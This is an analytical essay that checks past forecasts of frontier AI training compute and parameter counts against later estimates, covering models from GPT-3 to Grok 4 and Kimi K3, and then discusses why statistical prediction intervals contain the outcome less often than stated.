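Two years later, Epoch AI checked whether growth of four- to fivefold a year would have predicted the largest models of 2023. It started from GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and extended the trend to the release dates of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

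| Model | Release | Epoch's estimate (FLOP) | At 4× a year | At 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |

Both estimates lie between the two forecasts, at horizons of almost three years and three and a half years. Epoch fitted the growth rate to data up to May 2024, which included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The test therefore shows that a constant rate describes the period well, but not that anyone could have known the rate in 2020.

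Epoch recognised this and repeated the exercise with growth rates estimated only from models released before June 2020. Compute had grown 3.2-fold a year for all notable models and 6.9-fold for the ten largest. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at these rates gives 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 2 × 10²⁵ to 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Gemini Ultra. Epoch judged this reasonably consistent with the outcomes, and both models fall within their ranges. However, the top of the range is nearly nine times the bottom for GPT-4 and about fifteen times for Gemini Ultra.

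Someone forecasting the largest model would probably have used the growth rate for the ten largest, 6.9-fold. The resulting forecast would have been more than three times too high for GPT-4 and five to six times too high for Gemini Ultra.

Even the restricted test used some information that a forecaster in 2020 would not have had. The models came from before June 2020, but Epoch had collected many of the estimates later, tripling its data since 2022, and had changed its definition of a frontier model. Forecasts from rates published before GPT-4's release were less accurate. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling, applied from GPT-3, gives 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4, fourteen times too high. The 9.9-month doubling that Sevilla and colleagues published for large-scale models in 2022 gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than six times too low.

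GPT-4's own compute is poorly known, too. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, its guide to filling gaps in its database, uses GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" estimate, because it rests on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Epoch's 90% interval for such estimates is a factor of 31 either way, which for GPT-4 is about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Every forecast in this part of the comparison except OpenAI's would still be inside that interval if it were several times larger or smaller. A difference of a factor of two between a forecast and the estimate is therefore too small to show whether the forecast was accurate.

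### Grok 3 and Grok 4

The four- to fivefold annual growth rate can be tested on models released after May 2024, when Epoch recommended it as a baseline for future growth, before any adjustment for bottlenecks or speed-ups. The largest model then was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in December 2023. Extending the trend from that model gives 2.6 to 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3's release date, and Epoch estimates that Grok 3 used 3.5 × 10²⁶. For Grok 4's release date in July 2025, the trend gives 4.5 to 6.5 × 10²⁶, and Epoch's estimate is 5 × 10²⁶.

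These are excellent forecasts for horizons of 14 and 19 months, and nobody had fitted the growth rate to the outcomes. But checking them on the day of a new record makes them look better than they are. A line that assumes 4.5-fold growth was within a factor of two of the largest published estimate for about 15 of the 36 months between Gemini Ultra's release and December 2026. The line was too high by as much as a factor of six in the months before Grok 3, and it has been too high by more than a factor of two since early December 2025.

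Both records also came from xAI, a company founded in 2023 that was not among the three whose growth Epoch had analysed separately. Its previous model, Grok-2, used an estimated 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024, and Grok 3 used almost twelve times as much six months later. No trend fitted to xAI's earlier models would have predicted this jump. Without xAI, the largest estimate in July 2025 would have been GPT-4.5's 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the industry-wide forecast would have been two to three times too high.

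Extrapolations for individual companies were less accurate. Extending Epoch's trend for OpenAI's top models, 5.3-fold growth per year, from GPT-4 gives 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. That was 2.6 times too high. Extending the trend for Meta, 7.1-fold growth per year, from Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024 gives 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for April 2025, when Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth. That is almost three times the estimate for Behemoth.

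Outside estimates suggest that GPT-5, OpenAI's next major release, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has published neither figure. If those estimates are right, extending a 5.3-fold trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5's release in August 2025 gives a figure for training compute that is more than five times too high.

A company can make this choice because the final training run uses only part of its computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A company that spends a tenth of its research compute on final runs could make those runs several times larger without buying more chips, or make them smaller while its total computing power grows.

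Pretraining a larger model is also no longer the only way to improve one. When the European Union was drafting its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning after pretraining, on synthetic data and on distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. They can therefore release a better model without a larger training run, and extrapolating from past runs cannot predict when they will.

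### Can anyone check a forecast for 2026?

If training compute had kept growing four- to fivefold a year from Gemini Ultra, the largest model would have used 3.2 to 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's overview is still Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Based on published estimates, the forecast is therefore 6 to 13 times too high after three years.

That comparison may be worthless, because the newest model in the November 2026 copy of Epoch's table dates from September 2025. The table also has no entry for GPT-5, and Costa found no published compute estimates for the closed 2026 releases he examined.

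The best firsthand information about 2026 is Sam McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's Claude models that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. This is evidence against the idea that every leading model has kept growing fivefold a year. The biggest run could still have been larger, because the statement covers only most of one company's models. A single undisclosed run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP anywhere in the industry would be enough to match the forecast.

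Missing data also makes forecasts that are too high harder to identify than forecasts that are too low. The true record is at least as large as the largest published estimate, provided that estimate is accurate. A forecast below it, such as Epoch's 2022 projection, was therefore too low, whatever companies disclose later. A forecast above it could still be right if a larger model is undisclosed, and this possibility becomes harder to rule out as companies publish less.

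The definition of training compute can also change the answer. Epoch's total includes the compute used to train any pretrained component, but fine-tuning compute goes in a separate column. A model with a long reinforcement learning stage could therefore set a record only if that stage counts as training rather than fine-tuning.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before 1 June 2027. It plans to resolve the question using Epoch's data, estimates from other research organisations, or both. On the trend from Gemini Ultra, the largest model should have passed that level between October 2025 and February 2026. If no organisation publishes an estimate that high, the question could resolve as "no" even if such a model exists.

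### Forecasts now falling due

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, includes a forecast of training runs at a fictional leading company. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated the world's stock of AI chips, the leading company's share of it and the part of that share used for training, rather than simply extending a line through past models. For the scenario's model Agent-1, he assumed a stock equivalent to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips, a company share of 9%, and 40% of that share for training. This gives about 650,000 chips for eight months. With a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 30% utilisation, they would complete 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is Dean's figure.

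| Model in the scenario | End of training | Dean's forecast (FLOP) | Largest published estimate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | May 2025 | 1 × 10²⁷ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 3) |
| Agent-1 | February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |
| Agent-2 | March 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ | not yet due |

Judged by published estimates, the forecast for May 2025 was about three times too high and the one for February 2026 eight times too high. Dean's forecast growth from Agent-0 to Agent-2 averages 5.1-fold a year, almost exactly Epoch's rate for frontier language models. But his starting level was about twice what fivefold annual growth from Gemini Ultra would give for May 2025.

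Part of the excess may come from assigning all of a company's training compute to one model. If final training runs took no more than a tenth of the leading company's compute, as Epoch's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests, Dean's assumption of 40% would be at least four times too high. But Epoch's estimate covers only one company in one year, and only runs that led to released models. Dean's forecast includes models that a company might keep for internal use, so it can't be refuted from the public record. He also warned that the sections on how companies would use their compute depended on the scenario's rapid progress in AI capabilities.

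Other forecasts concern the number of large models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the size of the largest training run from hardware spending, chip prices and training time. In the median scenario, that size grows 4.6-fold a year. The paper then used the historical spread of model sizes to estimate how many other models would come near the largest. Its median forecast was 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. For 2027, the forecast was about 10 in the conservative scenario and about 80 in the aggressive one.

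Epoch's own table contains three such models: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. There may be only two under the forecast's rules, because Epoch counts models that share a pretraining run as one, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Elon Musk has said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on the same 3-trillion-parameter model, which suggests that they might also count once.

Two or three is far below 10, let alone 30, but the table can't give a fair count for January 2027 because it has no models from the previous fifteen months. McCandlish's disclosure makes the median less likely, since Anthropic would have been an obvious source of models above the threshold.

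*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts further ahead, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above the older European threshold of 10²⁵. Those forecasts have two years left, but its forecast for 2025 can already be checked. It predicted a median of 14 to 16 models a year, starting in 2025, with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. Epoch's table has four from the first eight months of 2025 (Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok 4). Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell just short, with 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP against a cutoff of 3.5 × 10²⁵. Incomplete coverage could explain some of this large shortfall.

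Forecasts for 2030 have risen. Epoch's 2022 projection gave a median of 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for that year, with an upper limit of about 3 × 10²⁹. *AI in 2030*, a later Epoch AI report, projects that current trends will lead to models with 1,000 times the compute of the largest model at the time the report was written. If that model was Grok 4, the new figure is 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than ten times the old median and above the old upper limit. At fivefold growth a year from July 2025, a model would reach that figure in late 2029. Any pause in growth since July 2025 makes that date harder to meet.

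### The misses in orders of magnitude

In the table below, a positive miss means the forecast was too high, and a miss of 1.0 is a factor of ten. Horizons run from the last data point or the starting model, except for Epoch's 2022 projection, whose horizon starts in 2022. Misses marked "provisional" compare a forecast with the largest published estimate and could shrink if a company disclosed a larger run.

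| Forecast | Growth per year | Horizon | Forecast (FLOP) | Outcome (FLOP) | Miss (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2018, from the reconstructed line | 11.5× | 2.6 years | 8 × 10²⁴ | GPT-3, 3.1 × 10²³ | +1.4 |
| OpenAI 2018, from AlphaGo Zero | 11.5× | 2.6 years | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | GPT-3, 3.1 × 10²³ | +2.6 |
| Epoch AI 2022, for the start of 2025 | about 4× | 3 years | 7.9 × 10²⁵ | Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10²⁵ | +0.2 |
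| Epoch AI 2022, for the largest model of 2025 | about 4× | 3–4 years | 7.9 × 10²⁵ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | −0.8 |
| Epoch AI 2024, hindcast with data to May 2024 | 4–5× | 2.8 years | 1.5–2.8 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ | −0.1 to +0.1 |
| Epoch AI 2024, hindcast with data to June 2020 | 3.2–6.9× | 2.8 years | 0.8–7 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ | −0.4 to +0.5 |
| Recommended rate from Gemini Ultra | 4–5× | 1.2 years | 2.6–3.5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 3, 3.5 × 10²⁶ | −0.1 to 0.0 |
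| Recommended rate from Gemini Ultra | 4–5× | 1.6 years | 4.5–6.5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.0 to +0.1 |
| Recommended rate from Gemini Ultra | 4–5× | 3 years | 3.2–6.3 × 10²⁷ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | +0.8 to +1.1, provisional |
| OpenAI's company trend from GPT-4 | 5.3× | 2 years | 5.5 × 10²⁶ | GPT-4.5, 2.1 × 10²⁶ | +0.4 |
| Dean, for May 2025 | chip-based | 1 month after publication | 1 × 10²⁷ | Grok 3, 3.5 × 10²⁶ | +0.5, provisional |
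| Dean, for February 2026 | chip-based | 10 months after publication | 4 × 10²⁷ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | +0.9, provisional |

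## How have extrapolations of parameter counts turned out?

Extrapolations of parameter counts have done much worse than extrapolations of training compute. In 2021, several people in the industry expected models to reach 100 trillion parameters, and some expected this by 2023. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with an estimated 1.8 trillion, and the leading models of late 2024 were probably several times smaller. Open-weight models have grown again since then, but Moonshot's Kimi K3, the largest of them when it was released in July 2026, has only 2.8 trillion.

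### A hundred trillion parameters by 2023

In an April conference keynote, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2021), said that model sizes were doubling every two and a half months. Google's first Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had 65 million parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion three years later. Huang expected multi-trillion-parameter models in 2022 and models of more than 100 trillion parameters by 2023. As "a very loose comparison", he added that the human brain has about 125 trillion synapses.

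The slide that Huang showed plots seven models on a logarithmic axis, from ELMo (94 million parameters, 2018) to GPT-3. We fitted a least-squares line to the seven models by publication date. It rises 1.35 OOM a year and reaches 100 trillion parameters in September 2022. By the day of GPT-4's release it reaches about 480 trillion, or 265 times GPT-4's estimated size. This line has more than twice as many points as the one through GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and they scatter around it by a believable 0.23 OOM. Even so, the 95% prediction interval for GPT-4's release date runs from 25 trillion to about 9,000 trillion, and its lower end is fourteen times GPT-4's estimated size.

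Huang's keynote also contained a reason for doubt. He said a trillion-parameter model would take three to four months to train on Selene, Nvidia's supercomputer. At that speed, a model a hundred times larger would take 25 to 33 years to train on the same amount of data.

In August 2021, Andrew Feldman, who runs the chip company Cerebras, applied the same number to GPT-4. "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters," he said in Knight's Wired article *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* (2021), adding that it would not be ready for several years. Cerebras was announcing hardware for models of up to 120 trillion parameters, but had tested it at that size only with synthetic models because no real model was that large. Feldman told VentureBeat (2021) that models had become 1,000 times larger in two years. Cerebras and Nvidia both sold hardware for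 training large models, which gave them a commercial reason to predict such models.

The figure of 100 trillion parameters also spread beyond the hardware makers. Hugging Face's *Large Language Models*, a blog post from October 2021, mentioned that people expected GPT-4 to be about that size. It put growth at tenfold a year and called this "another Moore's Law". The post criticised the trend and recommended smaller models, such as T0, which beat GPT-3 on many tasks at a sixteenth of the size. Tenfold annual growth from GPT-3 gives 110 trillion parameters by GPT-4's release, so the rumour and the trend seemed to confirm each other.

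In September 2021, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an online meetup that OpenAI was not aiming for 100 trillion parameters with GPT-4, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. He also said many people would be surprised by how much more powerful AI could become without more parameters. Alberto Romero, whose article that month had helped to spread the 100-trillion claim, describes its history in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*. Altman had asked the audience not to report his remarks, and Romero waited until April 2022 to publish a correction. Two graphics repeating the claim later collected about five million views on Twitter. In January 2023 Altman called the figure "complete bullshit", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*.

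SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, reported that GPT-4 was a sparse model with more than 1 trillion parameters. If the usual estimate of 1.8 trillion is right, the claim that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters was about 56 times too high.

### One dataset, two readings

The most careful study from this period, *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), found strong growth or none, depending on how it grouped the models. It used parameter counts for 238 notable models from the 1950s to 2022. Before 2018, sizes grew by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year. A single line fitted to the 129 later models rose by 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, or about eightfold, with an R² of 0.31.

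But the later models formed two clusters, with very few between 20 and 70 billion parameters. Villalobos and colleagues called this the parameter gap. They simulated a steady trend with random scatter and put the chance of such a wide gap at about one in 100,000, or 2% when they considered only language models. They favoured two explanations. The first is that developers had to split models above about 20 billion parameters across several machines, which took extra engineering and was worthwhile only for much larger models. The second is that GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model, and rivals who wanted to beat it mostly built even larger models.

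In separate fits to the clusters, parameter counts grew 0.5 OOM a year among the 102 models below the gap. The 27 models above it had no identifiable trend, with an R² of 0.00 and an interval for the slope from −0.4 to 0.2 OOM a year.

The table extends these readings, and the tenfold claim, to the end of 2024. The two fastest trends start from Google's PaLM and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, which *Scaling AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, identifies as the largest dense models publicly known at the time.

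| Reading | Growth per year | Starting point | Size at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10x every year" | 10× | Megatron-Turing NLG, 530 billion, October 2021 | 880 trillion |
| Single trend since 2018 | 8× | PaLM, 540 billion, April 2022 | 160 trillion |
| Models below the gap | 3× | 20 billion, mid-2022 | 360 billion |
| Models above the gap | none | 70 billion to 2 trillion | 70 billion to 2 trillion |

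At the end of 2024, the leading open-weight models included Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, Mistral Large 2 with 123 billion, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. All four fall within the range in the last row, as do GPT-4 and the estimates for the closed models that replaced it. The single trend was 240 times too high for DeepSeek-V3 and almost 90 times too high for GPT-4.

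The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single trend, which describes notable models in general rather than the largest. The sizes of those models also varied widely around the trend. If their release dates were evenly spread over four years, an R² of 0.31 implies a scatter of about 1.5 orders of magnitude, so a 95% interval for one new model would extend more than a factor of a thousand above and below the trend's prediction.

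A forecaster in 2022 also had good reasons to doubt that the trend was flat. Villalobos and colleagues warned that splitting so few models by both date and size risked overfitting. A fixed size cutoff also makes any upward trend look flatter, because only unusually large models pass it in early years, while ordinary ones pass it later. The range from 70 billion to 2 trillion parameters spans a factor of 29, so later models could easily fall within it.

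Still, the flat reading shows that the stated intervals greatly understated the uncertainty. The interval for the single trend's slope was 0.9 to 1.0 OOM a year, which excluded zero growth even though the largest models in the same dataset had stopped growing.

### Why the leading models shrank

By December 2024 the leading models had become smaller. Erdil wrote that the trend from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which was already much slower than the trends people had quoted in 2021, implied "close to 10 trillion parameters" by then. Calculating it exactly gives 7.7 trillion. He estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Even the lower forecast was therefore about 39 times too high for GPT-4o and 19 times too high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 21 months after GPT-4's release.

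Erdil's estimates rest largely on price and speed. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also produced 100 to 150 tokens a second, compared with at most 55 for GPT-4 Turbo. Using a model of the cost of running GPT-4 on rented Nvidia chips, he concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4. Such estimates are rough. The open-weight models Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 provide firmer evidence, because their sizes are public and they scored better on benchmarks than the original GPT-4.

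A chart of the largest model so far would not have shown the reversal, because a running maximum can't fall. It would have stayed at GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters, and the forecast of 7.7 trillion would have looked only about four times too high.

Erdil's first explanation is the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference, the running of the finished model, every time somebody uses it. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so if users process T tokens over a model's lifetime, the total compute is roughly:

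6ND + 2NT

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a dense model with 400 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens performs as well as one with 200 billion trained on 20 trillion. The smaller model takes 25% more compute to train (2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 1.9 × 10²⁵) but half as much per token to run, so it uses less compute overall after processing 12 trillion tokens for users. Developers had no reason to use more training compute to get a smaller model when they expected little use, but after 2022 they expected enough use to justify it.

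Distillation also helped make small models good enough. Erdil thought OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models. If so, the companies may have had larger models internally while the models they released shrank.

Developers had also changed their rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. Under the scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, parameters should grow about 5.5 times for a tenfold increase in compute. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should each grow about 3.2 times for the same increase. Their law, named after their model Chinchilla, implies roughly 20 training tokens (D) per parameter (N), and GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. Substituting D = 20N into the formula for training compute, C = 6ND, gives N = √(C/120). For GPT-3's compute,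 the best size would have been about 51 billion parameters, less than a third of what OpenAI used.

Reasoning models gave developers another reason to make models smaller. Such a model may generate ten tokens of hidden reasoning for each token the user sees, so the cost and speed of each token matter more.

The last cause is synthetic data, which is training data that a model generates. Producing high-quality examples can take a lot of compute, so a developer can use more compute per training token without adding parameters.

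Erdil identified the causes in hindsight and did not estimate how much each contributed, but a few were visible in advance. Hoffmann and colleagues published their result in March 2022, and Altman had said publicly six months earlier that AI could improve without more parameters. Both were more useful for forecasting GPT-4's size than any trend line fitted to earlier models.

### How compute kept growing

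Training compute is proportional to active parameters times training tokens, so it can grow while either of them shrinks. For example, Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, has 32 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens (Kimi Team, 2025, *Kimi K2*). It has less than a fifth of GPT-3's active parameters, but its training used about 52 times as much data and 9.5 times as much compute.

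Epoch AI estimates that language-model datasets have been growing 3.7-fold a year. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, the formula implies that active parameters grow only 1.35-fold a year. This figure is rough because the two rates come from different sets of models, and it is very sensitive to small changes in either rate. Active parameters would grow 1.08-fold a year if compute grew fourfold, the low end of Epoch's interval, and 1.6-fold if it grew sixfold, the high end. If developers increased their data slightly faster than their compute, active parameters would shrink.

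Growth in active parameters is therefore a small difference between two much larger growth rates. This helps explain why the parameter trend reversed while the compute trend only varied. The total parameter count is even harder to predict, because it also depends on how many unused experts a developer adds for each one in use.

### Sizes in 2025 and 2026

Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, because the change of scaling law could happen only once and he thought demand would grow more slowly than it had just after GPT-4. He also expected better hardware to make larger models affordable to run. The table gives developers' own figures for the open-weight models released since then, with some earlier models for comparison.

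| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | 540 billion |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.0 trillion | 32 billion |
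| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

From DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3, the total parameter count of the largest open-weight model grew about 2.5-fold a year. Moonshot AI called Kimi K3 the first open model in the 3-trillion-parameter class (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The figures for Kimi K3 come from Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*.

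Growth looks much smaller when measured from GPT-4. Kimi K3, released more than three years after GPT-4, has about 1.6 times its estimated total parameter count. Grok 3 and Grok 4 are only slightly larger than Kimi K3, based on Elon Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters. If the trend from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had continued, models would have reached 30 trillion parameters by the time Moonshot released Kimi K3.

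Musk and xAI have announced much larger models. In November 2025 Musk told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters and launch in early 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. In August he had promised it before the end of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large*, which was published after that deadline had passed. xAI has also announced a model with 10 trillion parameters.

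By June 2026 xAI had finished training a smaller model, Grok V9-Medium, with 1.5 trillion parameters. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) described it as about three times the size of the model then in production. That would put the production model at around 500 billion parameters, a sixth of Musk's figure for Grok 4. xAI built Grok 4.5 on the new model and began testing it privately at SpaceX and Tesla, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*.

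A forecaster who drew a line from Grok 4 to the announced 6 trillion parameters would have expected model size to double within a year, but the model that reached testers had half as many parameters as Grok 4. An announced size is useful evidence of a company's plans, but it does not belong on a chart of past models until the company releases the model.

### Scoring Erdil's forecasts

Erdil put an 80% probability on most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, having more parameters than GPT-4. He expected these models in the first half of 2025. Too little has been disclosed to tell whether he was right. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the sizes of GPT-5 and Claude 4, and the competing estimates for GPT-5, 1.3 trillion and 4.1 trillion parameters, are on either side of GPT-4's size, which is itself an estimate. Grok 3 supports his forecast if Musk's figure is right. The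 open-weight models of that period were all smaller than GPT-4, but most of their developers were behind the frontier, and he may not have meant to include these models.

In his second forecast, he gave a 60% probability that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after those first releases. If the period starts with Grok 3 in February 2025, he would be wrong only if someone released a model of about 30 trillion parameters by early 2028. The largest model xAI has announced is a third of that size, so he will probably be right unless a closed model is far larger than anyone has disclosed.

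But that conclusion depends on the starting point. A tenfold increase in three years takes growth of 2.15-fold a year, and open-weight models have grown faster than that. If the starting point is Kimi K2, which had 1 trillion parameters in July 2025, a 10-trillion-parameter model by mid-2028 would prove him wrong.

He also guessed that, given their budgets, most customers would prefer models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters to much larger ones. He estimated that running a 100-trillion-parameter model on existing hardware would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens, fifty times the price of the original GPT-4. So far, the largest models with disclosed parameter counts have stayed within his range of 1 to 10 trillion.

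### Total and active parameters give different answers

Whether growth has resumed depends on the starting date and on whether one counts total or active parameters. Since DeepSeek-V3, the largest open-weight models have grown by a factor of 4.2 in total parameters and 2.8 in active ones. Compared with PaLM in 2022, Kimi K3 has five times as many total parameters but less than a fifth as many active ones.

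Forecasters have to predict total and active parameter counts separately, because the ratio between them isn't fixed. From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the total count grew 2.4-fold and the active count 1.3-fold. From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, the total grew 2.8-fold and the active count 3.3-fold.

A short trend line fitted to the total parameter counts of four recent models, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3, rises about 2.3-fold a year and predicts roughly 5.4 trillion parameters for July 2027. The 95% prediction interval runs from 1.4 to 21 trillion, and its lower end is half the size of Kimi K3. All four models came from companies that were catching up with a size OpenAI had probably reached by 2023. Such catch-up growth may not last, and it did not last for early language models.

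## Why do stated intervals miss more often than they should?

A 95% prediction interval should contain the outcome 19 times out of 20, but its coverage, the share of outcomes it actually contains, is usually lower. The statistician Rob Hyndman and his colleagues tested intervals from exponential smoothing, a standard family of forecasting methods, on held-back data. According to his blog post *Prediction intervals too narrow* (Hyndsight, 2014), the 95% intervals may contain only 71% to 87% of outcomes. At 80% coverage, a 95% interval misses four times as often as it should.

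### Chatfield's reasons

*Calculating Interval Forecasts* (Chatfield, 1993) reviews methods of computing intervals and explains why the results tend to be too narrow. Chatfield repeated the reasons in a 1998 chapter, *Prediction Intervals* (not the actuarial notes of the same title). Four of these reasons apply directly to trend lines for AI models.

One reason is that forecasters treat estimated quantities as if they knew them exactly. Chatfield considered this a small problem for long series but a possible concern below about 50 observations, and a trend line for frontier models rarely has more than ten. If a forecaster treats the fitted line as exact, they might draw a "95%" band of 1.96 times the measured scatter on each side. With yearly data, that band contains the next year's value only 86% of the time with ten points, 73% with five and 52% with three, even if the trend is straight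 and continues. The regression and random-walk formulas given earlier correct for this, but a band drawn by eye does not.

Forecasters also choose the model using the same data they fit it to. They may try several start dates, drop an outlier or add a bend to the trend line, and then compute the interval as though they had considered only the final model. Chatfield notes that standard least-squares theory doesn't apply here, and that the chosen model will seem to fit better than it really does. For AI models, the choice of data and trend can matter more than the scatter around any one line.

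In Chatfield's best example of this problem, David Draper assessed ten econometric models for predicting the price of oil from data up to 1980. Their forecasts for 1990 were often very different, and none of the ten intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that only about 20% of the total variance came from uncertainty about the future within the selected model, which is normally the only part an interval includes. If the errors are normal, a stated 95% interval that leaves out the other 80% of the variance covers only about 62% of outcomes.

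Third, errors may not follow a normal distribution. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, examined about 630,000 errors from models fitted to yearly series, most of them economic. The errors looked normal within about two standard deviations of zero, but extreme errors were more common than a normal distribution implies. To make artificial series behave like the real ones, they had to add shocks of more than five times the usual standard deviation in about 1% of years. Chatfield warns that an outlier does the most damage when it comes just before the forecast begins, as AlphaGo Zero did for anyone extending OpenAI's 2018 trend.

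Finally, the future may not resemble the past. Chatfield mentions the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf war, which suddenly changed many economic series. He also quotes the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, who considered it "extremely difficult or impossible" to predict turning points in economic cycles.

Chatfield also points out that when a forecast depends on other forecasts, an interval that treats those as known will be too narrow. Dean's forecast of training runs, for example, required forecasts of the world's chip stock and of one company's share of it.

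The formulas for prediction intervals work well when their assumptions hold. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (freerangestats.info, 2016) tested them on artificial series, fitting a statistical model to 90 observations of each and forecasting the next ten. When the software had the correct form of the model, the intervals contained only slightly fewer outcomes than they should, but nobody knows the correct form for the size of AI models.

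### Errors in fitting and errors in forecasting

A fitted line is as close as possible to the points used to draw it, but not to later points. Forecasters who judge their likely error by how well the line fits will therefore underestimate that error.

If a trend is straight and its scatter is independent, a line fitted to five yearly points typically misses the next year's value by about 1.9 times the points' typical distance from the line. The ratio is 3.2 with three points and 1.35 with ten. The regression formula for intervals already includes this effect, so the effect explains why a good-looking fit misleads people but not why properly computed intervals also miss too often.

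In practice, the difference can be larger than the formula allows. In *Sampling Distributions of Post-Sample Forecasting Errors*, Makridakis and Winkler (1989) found "quite large and somewhat variable" discrepancies between fitting errors and the errors of actual forecasts. They complained that statistical theory concentrated on fitting errors, although forecasting errors matter most in applied work.

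Faraway and Chatfield found a similar discrepancy when they fitted neural networks to a well-known series of airline data. The standard deviation of one-step forecast errors was typically about twice that of the fitting errors. More complicated networks fitted the old data better but forecast the new data worse, so the ratio of forecast to fitting error was even larger. If errors are normal and their true standard deviation is twice the one used to compute an interval, a 95% interval will contain the actual value 67% of the time, and an 80% interval will contain it 48% of the time.

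### Coverage in the M-competitions

The largest tests of forecasting methods are the M-competitions, which Makridakis started. The organisers give participants many time series, hold back the most recent values and compare them with the forecasts.

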